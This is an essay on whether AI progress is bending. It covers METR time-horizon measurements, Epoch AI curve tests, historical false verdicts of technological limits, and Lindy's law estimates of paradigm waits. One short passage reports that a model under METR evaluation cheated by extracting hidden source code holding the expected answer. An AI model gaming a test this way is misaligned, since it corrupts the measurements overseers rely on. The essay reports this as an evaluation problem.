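The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed and also calls for more rigorous evaluation of forecasts. It does not address the scores of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

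### Predicting models that the curve hasn't seen

A better way to choose between curves is to fit them without the most recent models and see which curve best predicts those models' results. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning programming.

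Epoch AI tried eight curves, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. Then it added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. The overall conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models and using daily values so that frequent releases didn't count as faster progress.

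The ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't establish an exact growth rate.

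WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent RL has trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Still, the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check.

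This test is incomplete as a check for a bend because none of its eight curves can level off gradually. Six can't slow down at all, and the other two can change pace only abruptly. Epoch AI was looking for acceleration and didn't include a sigmoid. The test is still evidence against an early bend. If reasoning models had been flattening before the spring of 2026, a straight line should have predicted scores that were too high, and it would probably not have performed best.

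Epoch AI's best curve and Ge and colleagues' two-part model both divide past progress into base models and reasoning, and both attribute most of the recent speed to reasoning. They differ in whether the reasoning trend continues as a straight line or an S-curve, and the data up to early 2026 contained very little that could distinguish the two.

### How fast the measures are rising now

The growth rate depends on the measure and on where the trend starts:

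| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 2019 to January 2026 | doubles every 196 days |
| METR's 50% horizon | 2023 to January 2026 | doubles every 131 days |
| METR's 50% horizon | 2024 to January 2026 | doubles every 89 days |
| Record ECI score | September 2024 to September 2026 | 14 points a year |
| Anthropic's internal index | since October 2025 | 1.9 times its earlier pace |

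The METR rates predate the March correction, which lowered the estimates for the latest models most and would lengthen the recent doubling times somewhat. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old task suite and 89 on the new one. Changing the tasks can therefore shift the apparent growth rate by about a fifth even when the models stay the same, so a bend of that size isn't good evidence of a change in AI progress.

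The figure for Anthropic comes from METR researchers who examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the 95 percent interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate for well-defined tasks is about double the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the speedup and attributes perhaps 80 percent of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion.

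Readers have good reasons to be careful with this result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index measures easily checked tasks, and the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The unreleased models made this reading implausible. Outsiders who watch only public releases may therefore see a plateau when a company is holding models back.

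Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models complete at 80 percent reliability grew dramatically more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks and real work is messier. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a bend. Growth can also stay slower on real tasks than on benchmarks for years without either trend bending. But his evidence adds to the doubts about using METR's tasks to forecast useful research.

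### Where the time horizon stops working

On 8 May 2026, the same day it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR has timed people on five of those 31, and the times for the rest are estimates. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit.

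A horizon is the point where a fitted curve crosses 50 percent success, so the shape of that curve matters more as the data run out. METR examined this in March 2026, using Opus 4.6 as its main example:

| How METR calculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
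| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Correcting for errors and leaving out public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour result seems backwards, since removing the model's failures on very easy tasks improves its record but shortens its horizon. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and the standard formula can fit those failures only by making the success curve shallower, which also moves its 50 percent point toward longer tasks. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and moves that point back toward shorter tasks.

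The correction for timing errors is the least certain of these. People's times vary widely, with 80 percent of individual timings falling within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times in a noisy set tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR couldn't remove the noise, so it added more, measured the effect, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. It emphasises that readers shouldn't rely heavily on the resulting numbers.

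At its inflection point, an S-curve is one doubling below the exponential it first followed, and the last row of the table is more than one doubling below the first. Correcting for errors made no substantial difference to models before Opus 4.5. A reasonable change of method can therefore add a bend at the recent end of the trend, where people are looking for one, without moving the older points much. METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations.

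Cheating by models is another problem. In June 2026, METR began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the trend would hold under a better statistical model. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need for it, but Nguyen and Fithian let it rise unevenly. Their method scored better than a variant of METR's on all 12 tests with tasks that weren't used to fit it. The largest improvements were for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, whose estimates had been distorted because difficulty stays flat for tasks that take people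 2 to 30 minutes.

That flat stretch could easily produce a false bend, since growth in the horizon would appear to speed up while models crossed it and slow down afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might also be unusually flat or steep beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. But they don't dispute the exponential growth itself. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it to METR's units, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). So the exponential isn't an artefact of METR's straight-line assumption, at least up to Mythos Preview in May 2026, where their data end.

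METR itself has continued with other methods. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities AI research requires are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. In January, one of the time-horizon method's main developers had already written for METR that many people overstate the method's precision.

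### A procedure for a suspected bend

Someone who thinks progress is levelling off can avoid most of these problems by setting the terms of the test before the next models arrive.

1. Choose one measure and write down the rival curves, including at least one that levels off and one that doesn't. Fit them all to the same models and judge them by the same kind of error. For time horizons, use logarithms, or the latest models will decide the result alone.
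2. Work out how large the gap between the curves should be by a given date, and compare it with the measurement error. If the suspected S-curve has reached only a quarter of its ceiling, it will be less than half a doubling behind, and a single new score can't settle anything.
3. Keep the tasks fixed. If the testers change them or correct their method, recalculate the scores of older models too, and refit every curve.
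4. Judge the curves on models released after the fit. Changing the ceiling after each failed prediction turns the claim into one that no result could count against.
5. Look for the same bend on a second measure that still has plenty of unsolved tasks. A benchmark that models have nearly completed will flatten even if they keep improving.
6. Check whether training compute had been growing more slowly, or whether companies kept their best models private, since either can bend the trend too.

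A forecaster starting in late 2026 should find the ECI more useful than METR's horizon, because METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models. Suppose the record ECI score has been rising 14 points a year and the forecaster suspects that the pace has just halved. If so, the record would be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months. One strong release could close that gap, since Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 5 points apart. After a year the gap would be 7 points, and a 5-point jump would no longer close it.

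## Earlier verdicts of exhaustion and what followed

Even a shortfall too large for one release to close may be temporary. People have often declared a technology exhausted, and some of those verdicts are now old enough to check. The most useful verdicts are recorded with their original reasoning, so a reader can see where it went wrong or why it held.

### How optical lithography outlived its limit

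In optical lithography, chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Finer patterns make faster chips. From 1977 onwards, industry experts repeatedly announced that the method was nearly finished. Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) draws on interviews with more than a hundred people to explain why these predictions kept failing.

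The experts started from a standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1 \, \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the lens's size, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens and the resist. In the late 1970s, engineers put k₁ at about 1 and the shortest practical wavelength at about 240 nanometres. They also thought the aperture couldn't go much above 0.167. These numbers give a limit of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

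The figure for the aperture seemed well founded. A larger lens prints finer lines but keeps them sharp over a shallower depth, equal to 0.5 λ/NA². Chipmakers wanted this depth to be three times the smallest feature, to leave a margin for error. With k₁ at 1, that requirement fixes the largest usable aperture:

$$\frac{0.5\,\lambda}{NA^2} = 3\,\frac{\lambda}{NA} \quad\Rightarrow\quad NA = \frac{0.5}{3} \approx 0.167$$

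The formula for depth was physics, but the 3 was a customer's preference. During the 1980s chipmakers got much better at managing focus and learned to work with a ratio of about 1. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon built lenses that engineers had considered impossible a few years earlier, and better resists and process control lowered k₁. Each change moved the limit, even with the wavelength held at 240 nanometres:

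| | k₁ | Aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger lenses | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.56 microns |
| Largest lens at a focus ratio of 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 microns |
| Best laboratory value of k₁ | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 microns |

By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns, which at the industry's pace meant optical lithography would need replacing within three or four years. They were wrong again, and it went on printing the most advanced chips until around 2019. The trade site SemiWiki describes it as reaching 14 nanometres. That was the name of a chip generation whose finest lines were closer to 26 nanometres wide, still almost eight times finer than the 1994 limit.

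Acting on these forecasts, IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to the engineer Fabian Pease, electron beams had drawn lines narrower than 100 nanometres as early as 1960. He concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. Optical lithography also kept improving, which raised the standard its rivals had to meet. Henderson notes that the first X-ray machines were meant to produce features of 1 to 1.5 microns, and that by 1994 they would have had to reach about 0.1 microns.

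Optical lithography did eventually become too cumbersome. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* reports that making a five-nanometre chip might take as many as a hundred steps without extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The experts of 1978 were right that a much shorter wavelength would eventually prevail, but they expected it before 1990, about thirty years too early.

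### A limit that held

Processor clock speeds are a case where the pessimists were right. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

C is the transistor's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, V is the voltage, and f is the number of times it switches per second. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage to 70 percent of their previous values, C also falls to 70 percent and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, and its area also falls by about half. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, run 40 percent faster and give off no more heat.

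The recipe works only while the voltage keeps falling. As designers lower the voltage at which a transistor turns on, it leaks more current when it is supposed to be off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering that threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. The figure comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so better design of an ordinary transistor can't improve it. By around 2005, voltages had levelled off at roughly one volt. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink halves each transistor's area but leaves its power unchanged, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

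In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that processors on the existing trend would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Intel still hoped to reach 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of its main processor. Clock speeds had risen about a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004. They have less than doubled in the two decades since, and the fastest desktop processors now run at about 6 gigahertz.

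The limit applied to the speed of a single processor, so chipmakers put many processors on each chip. Total computing power kept growing, and AI benefited greatly because it can split its calculations among thousands of processors.

### Whether technologies follow S-curves

In hindsight both histories look like S-curves. Henderson found that lithography's progress matched the textbook shape very closely, even though every forecast of its ceiling had failed. She points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, analysts could have said that anyone could have predicted the switch from the Rayleigh criterion.

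In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the theory that a technology's performance follows a smooth S-curve. They followed 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Performance tended instead to stay flat for long periods and then improve sharply. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once, and sometimes not at all.

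A follow-up by Sood, James and colleagues (2012), *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, used 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets. The team built a model in which performance jumps, stays flat, and then jumps again. This model predicted performance better than the traditional models, which included exponential growth and three kinds of S-curve.

If technologies often pause between improvements, a pause is weak evidence that no more are coming. This may apply less well to AI, because the 2005 study covered hardware, where a new generation of products can take years to develop. Also, a record changes only when somebody releases a better product, so a chart of records can move in steps even while the research behind it advances smoothly.

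Forecasters make similar mistakes outside technology races. Astral Codex Ten describes official forecasters repeatedly predicting that solar installation would level off and that birth rates would stop falling, but both trends continued.

### The price of better image recognition

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made a similar forecast for AI in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (July 2020). They reviewed 1,058 research papers to estimate how much computing power had gone into better results in five areas, including image recognition and translation. On ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs, the computation needed to run a model had grown with the ninth power of performance, which they defined as one divided by the error rate. The processing power used for training had grown with roughly the fourteenth power. For three of the other areas, the exponent was around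 50.

Cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 percent to 5 percent means multiplying performance by 2.3. Raising 2.3 to the fourteenth power gives a factor of about 100,000. Thompson and colleagues estimated that training such a model would cost around $100 billion, compared with $1 million for the record holder of 2020. With an exponent of 9, the factor would be only about 1,800 and the cost about $2 billion. Another kind of curve fitted the data about equally well and gave a cost of $10 billion billion.

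They concluded that deep learning would not reach such targets "along current trends", and that the field needed far more efficient methods or a different kind of machine learning. They expected researchers to look for both, and pointed out that algorithms had improved quickly. Their data suggested that three years of algorithmic improvement had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power.

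The ImageNet forecast has held up reasonably well. By 2022 the record error had fallen to about 9 percent, which the two exponents imply should take between 9 and 30 times as much computation. The forecast for object detection, in which a program finds and outlines the things in a picture, has fared much worse. The record error in 2020 was 46.7 percent. In 2023 a system called Co-DETR reduced it to 34 percent, which by the 2020 formula should have taken millions of times as much computation and cost trillions of dollars. The formula described how researchers had improved their systems up to 2020, and they later found ways that needed far less computation.

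Thompson and colleagues also misjudged what companies would pay for. They considered $100 billion prohibitive, and nobody spent that much on labelling photographs, but companies were willing to spend tens of billions on a single system for training language models.

In a forum discussion of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the essayist Gwern complained that the first version had ignored a dozen earlier papers on scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling law six months before. On Ord's reading, that law implies that compute grows with the twentieth power of accuracy, an even steeper increase than Thompson and colleagues found for ImageNet. Loss and labelling errors are measured on different scales, but both groups had observed severely diminishing returns in the same year, and Kaplan's group took the result as a reason to build bigger models. Who was right depended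 on how useful each small improvement would be, which couldn't be determined from the exponent.

Thompson and colleagues reported that the computing power behind leading systems had risen about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, mostly because researchers ran more machines for longer. They argued that this pace couldn't last, and they were right on that point, since training compute now grows about fourfold a year.

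### Marcus's wall

Marcus published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, which made the title one of the most ridiculed in the field. He defended the essay in early 2025 in *Five ways in which the last 3 months … have vindicated "Deep learning is hitting a wall"*, writing that it had never ruled out another leap and that he had been agnostic about how many would follow.

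He says one of its central claims was that adding data and compute to pure language models would not produce AGI, so the field would need new techniques. He counts reasoning models as evidence for his view because companies had to find something besides larger pretraining runs, and the gains came mainly in mathematics and programming.

This is a fair defence of the claim about AGI, but a much weaker reply on whether progress was ending. Reasoning models are pretrained language models with further training, and companies built them within about two and a half years of the essay. If every technique that gets past an obstacle counts as evidence that there was a wall, then both a stall and rapid progress would support Marcus's claim. The essay also didn't give a date, a measure or a level at which progress would stop.

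Marcus had also recommended neurosymbolic methods, and he sees himself as partly vindicated by R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its training used explicit rules to check some answers. But those rules are in the software that grades the model, and the finished model is an ordinary neural network. R1 therefore shows that rules are useful for training, but it doesn't establish Marcus's larger claim that an intelligent system needs symbols inside it.

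His warnings about errors held up better. In early 2025 the latest systems, including OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, still invented facts and made mistakes in reasoning. Marcus concedes that his essay didn't anticipate how well such a tool might work. He also expected the leading companies to have similarly capable models and compete on price until language models became a commodity. Several companies did reach the frontier, but Anthropic's revenue still grew more than tenfold in 2025.

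### Fifteen slow months

The best evidence for a general slowdown came after GPT-4. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the top ECI score rose only from 125.8 to 130.0. The rates below use the rounded scores for later models:

| Period | Top ECI score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 125.8 to 130.0 | about 3 |
| June to December 2024 | 130 to 141 | about 22 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | 141 to 150 | about 14 |
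| August 2025 to June 2026 | 150 to 162.5 | about 15 |

Marcus argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. In June 2024 the journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete predicted that the next generation would bring a much smaller jump than GPT-4 had. He cited marginal improvements since GPT-4, rumours from inside the companies, a shortage of good training data, possible limits to learning by predicting words, and benchmarks that didn't measure what people care about.

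This was a sensible reading of the evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the record rose about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that pace it would have gained 10 points in fifteen months, but it gained about 4. That shortfall of nearly 6 points exceeds the 5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a careful forecaster could have concluded, correctly, that the trend had slowed. Within six months, o1 more than made up the difference.

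Progress looked flat partly because the period began with GPT-4, an exceptional model that competitors needed time to match. Companies also made progress that top scores didn't measure. By late 2024, running a model had become almost a thousand times cheaper in less than two years, according to Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* The lower cost helped later, when reasoning models began to write thousands of words before each answer.

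### Pretraining fades and reasoning takes over

In November 2024, insiders began to confirm the pessimists' suspicions. Obsolete cites a Reuters interview in which Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the most influential advocates of scaling, said that results from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. It also cites a report by The Information on Orion, a model OpenAI was developing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship model. Some employees who used Orion found a far smaller gain than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and possibly no improvement in programming.

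These reports relied heavily on unnamed employees. Sutskever had also founded a company with much less money than its competitors, so he had an interest in persuading people that enormous training runs weren't the way forward. But the description of Orion was largely accurate. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and soon withdrew it.

OpenAI had released an early version of o1 in September 2024, two months before these reports. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, by the think tank CFG, replied that pretraining was only one part of development, and that later training and longer thinking were still producing gains. It compared AI with the car industry at a time when combustion engines were improving more slowly and the first hybrids and electric cars were entering the market.

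There was already public evidence that longer thinking could substitute for a bigger model. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had told an audience that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, so the same ratio might not hold for language, but the result was a good reason not to treat a slowdown in pretraining as a slowdown in AI.

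Obsolete reached nearly the same conclusion. Its author thought that returns to pretraining were plateauing, but not deep learning as a whole, and his main doubt was whether longer thinking would be affordable. He still expected AI to improve more slowly than it had since 2012, but progress sped up on the ECI, which doesn't go back that far. In June he had also written that one consequence of deep learning hitting a wall would be a collapse in AI investment, which has grown enormously since.

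Critics of scaling were right that progress from pretraining had slowed. But the overall ECI record has since risen more than twice as fast as the record for non-reasoning models, so a forecast of the whole field based on pretraining alone would have been far too pessimistic.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users found it only modestly better than o3, the company's reasoning model from April, and Marcus called it overdue and overhyped. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 9 points above o1, close to the usual gain for eight months. It scored more than 24 points above GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of that gain in smaller steps.

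Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, on what was probably a smaller base model. The name GPT-5 encouraged people to assume otherwise, because each earlier number in the series had brought a huge increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI almost certainly hadn't made such an increase for GPT-5, so the model couldn't show that one had failed.

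Epoch AI's estimate still partly supports the critics. OpenAI had tried a much larger model and then chose a smaller one for its flagship, apparently because larger pretraining runs were a poor use of its chips at the time. That fits Ord's claim that pretraining had lost momentum, but it doesn't imply that the paradigm had. By June 2026 the top score had risen another 12.5 points.

### Why the processor verdict held

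The processor limit came from the behaviour of electrons at room temperature, which engineers couldn't change while they kept using ordinary transistors. The lithography limit came partly from lens sizes and the demands of customers. Both appeared as constants in the formulas, but people had strong reasons to improve them and did. Thompson and colleagues' projection likewise held the efficiency of existing methods fixed, and how much it mattered in practice depended on how much anybody would pay.

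The processor verdict was also based on direct measurements, which showed that voltages had stopped falling and chips were getting hotter with each generation. Equivalent evidence for AI would be a smaller exponent in the scaling law, or a loss close to its floor. The late-2024 reports and the complaints about GPT-5 were about disappointing products, which can have many causes.

So a forecaster can ask what a claimed limit holds fixed and whether anyone could change it. This helps but isn't foolproof, since the lithography experts had considered larger lenses and rejected them for reasons that looked sound. The comparison also includes only one confirmed limit, so the apparent difference could be an accident of which cases people discuss.

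Well-known false alarms are a selected sample, because a wrong prediction of a wall makes a good story and a correct one is easily forgotten once the field has moved on. Astral Codex Ten's examples of trends that continued past their predicted end come from a mock hall of fame for such mistakes, as does the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. The same essay mentions that the airspeed record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Henderson cites aerospace engineers who predicted the limits of the piston engine from basic physics.

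In an older case from AI, Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first neural networks, wrote in 1960 that adding connections would soon overload an ordinary computer. Thompson and colleagues report that researchers later abandoned much of this work for lack of computing power, and that deep learning was still too slow for large-scale uses in 2009. Anyone who had dismissed Rosenblatt's worry because earlier warnings about computers had failed would have waited about half a century for computers that were fast enough. To estimate how often such verdicts are right, someone would have to collect them before knowing how they turned out.

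The recent AI verdicts also share a bias, because they all date from years when companies were rapidly increasing the compute, money and people they put into AI. Their failure is evidence that returns had not already collapsed, but it is very weak evidence about what will happen if those inputs stop growing so fast around 2030.

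## Estimating the wait for a successor

If AI stalls around 2030, the length of the stall depends on how soon researchers find another method and how quickly companies can scale it up. The lengths of past plateaus give a rough range, which is very wide.

### Two plateaus that ended and one that didn't

For years, speech recognition relied on Gaussian mixture models, which describe each sound as a blend of bell curves. Researchers tracked progress on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls, by the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that the rate fell from 43 percent in 1995 to 19.3 percent in 2000 and 15.2 percent in 2004. They regard the 2004 result as the old method's peak. People get about 4 percent of the words wrong.

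In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published a post-mortem on speech recognition. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quotes his claim that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001" and that funders then pulled out. A reader on Econlib (2010) objected that the Switchboard curve in Fortner's chart simply ended in 2002. IBM's 2004 score also suggests that errors were still falling after 2001, though it comes from a different evaluation. Whether or not progress had stalled, researchers showed in 2011, a year after his post-mortem, that deep neural networks made far fewer mistakes.

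*Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) compares the old method with a deep network trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The old method had an error rate of 23.6 percent and the deep network 17.0 percent. A network with one wide layer and as many parameters as a seven-layer network had an error rate of 22.6 percent, against 17.1 percent for the deeper one, so size alone didn't explain the gain. By 2015 Saon and colleagues had reached 8.0 percent on Switchboard. Over the decade to 2020, speech recognisers overtook professional transcribers on two of the most commonly studied benchmarks, according to *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021).

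Object detection went through a shorter plateau. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark in which programs find and label objects in photographs, progress was slow from 2010 to 2012, and the small gains came mostly from combining existing systems. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) then applied a deep network to the problem. On the 2010 test, an updated version of the new system scored 53.7 percent, compared with 40.4 for the best earlier system. An older system that used the same method to pick out candidate regions of each image scored 35.1, so most of the gain probably came from the network.

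Progress can stall when no successor follows, as it did with airspeed records. The official record for a crewed jet aircraft rose from 976 kilometres an hour in 1945 to 3,332 in 1965 and 3,530 in 1976, where it still stands. Engineers knew how to go faster. A rocket plane had reached 7,274 in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft reached 10,870 in 2004. But Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the economic and regulatory will to develop something better was missing.

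| Field | Old method near its end | Successor | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech, word errors | 15.2% in 2004 | deep networks from 2011, 8.0% by 2015 | about 7 years |
| Object detection, precision | slow gains from 2010, 40.4% at best | deep networks from 2013, 53.7% | about 3 years |
| Crewed jet airspeed | 3,530 km/h in 1976 | none | 50 years so far |

The two waits that ended are closer to one observation than two, because deep learning ended both. Deep learning was also an old idea. Girshick and colleagues note that researchers used the relevant kind of network heavily in the 1990s, then lost interest when a rival method did better. Neglected papers may contain a similar idea today. But someone who knew in 2004 that a neglected idea would eventually win still wouldn't have known which one, or that the wait would be seven years rather than twenty.

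### Lindy's law

With so few cases, Alexander falls back on a rule for predicting how long something will last when you know only its age. Lindy's law, in his version, is that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has continued already. If T is the age so far, the probability that it lasts at least another t years is

$$P(\text{lasting a further } t \text{ years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

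He explains the reasoning with a geyser. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that this one last erupted ten minutes ago. If the visitor has arrived at a random moment between two eruptions, the share of the interval that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When T minutes have passed since the last eruption, the wait will be longer than another t minutes only if that share is below T/(T+t), which has probability T/(T+t). The visitor should therefore give even odds that the geyser erupts within the next ten minutes. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption during the visit is very unlikely.

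In May 2026, Alexander used the rule on Astral Codex Ten to estimate when a new paradigm as important as the transformer would arrive. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait was nine years. The chance of going three more years without a successor was 9/12, or 75 percent, which left a 25 percent chance of one arriving within that time. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a median wait of sixteen years and a 25 percent chance within about five. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should take short timelines seriously.

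The conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula also gives a 50 percent chance that the next advance as big as the transformer takes more than nine years, a 25 percent chance that it takes more than 27, and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 81. Alexander calls the rule a useful upper bound because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast, but the rule still allows for a long wait.

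### Other distributions, other waits

The formula is one member of a family called Pareto or power-law distributions. A more general version raises it to a power k:

$$P = \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{k}$$

Alexander's version has k = 1. A larger k makes long waits less likely. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signs of alien technology might last, derives a power law from the assumption that expected remaining life is proportional to age. If "as long again" describes the mean, k is 2, and the median wait for a nine-year-old paradigm is under four years instead of nine. With k = 1, the mean is infinite. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) notes the same problem for all power laws with such heavy tails.

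Paradigm lifetimes need not follow a power law. If new paradigms arrive at a constant rate, the age of the current one doesn't affect the expected wait for the next, just as a long run of tails doesn't make heads more likely on the next toss. The rate then has to be estimated from history, and the estimate depends on the starting date. By Alexander's dates, one advance as big as the transformer has arrived in the 16 years since deep learning took off, and two in the 59 years since the multi-layer perceptron.

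| Assumption, for a paradigm nine years old | 25% chance within | Even chance within | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, k = 0.5 | 7 years | 27 years | 56% |
| Power law, k = 1 (Alexander) | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Power law, k = 2 | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 10% |
| Constant rate, one arrival in 16 years | 4.6 years | 11 years | 29% |
| Constant rate, two arrivals in 59 years | 8.5 years | 20 years | 51% |

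Nothing shows that AI paradigms follow any of these. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. Biologists can test which curve applies to species because they have many lifetimes to plot. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) treats extinction as memoryless if the number of survivors forms a straight line against time when only the survivor axis is logarithmic, and as following a power law if the line is straight when both axes are logarithmic. Extinction was memoryless among even-toed hoofed mammals, so an old species was no safer than a young one. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models has six entries, far too few for this test.

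*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes a more basic criticism of the rule, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in a similar form. Most processes have their own time scales, and a forecaster who knows them should use them. Gott was 46.3 years old on 27 May 1993, so the formula gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139, which is clearly wrong even without a detailed model of ageing. AI research also has time scales, such as how long it takes to train a researcher, raise money or build a data centre, but none of them determines when somebody will have a good idea.

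Alexander's starting date also doesn't match the runway argument. He measures the wait from 2026, but the wait that matters begins when language models stall, which would be later. Suppose they stall in 2029. By his formula, there is a 25 percent chance that a successor will already have arrived, leaving no wait. If it hasn't, the transformer will be twelve years old, and the median wait from then will be another twelve years.

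That second figure is probably too pessimistic, because it counts every year without a successor as evidence that successors are hard to find, which is only good evidence if people were looking. Alexander thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling the current one still improves results. If he is right, nine years without a replacement for the transformer are weak evidence of how long a serious search would take, which removes much of the basis for his own Lindy calculation.

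### What is already on the shelf

Alexander expects a short wait mainly because companies already have proposals for new paradigms. If scaling stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try these out, after which progress resumes. His estimate therefore depends on what the proposals are and how well they work.

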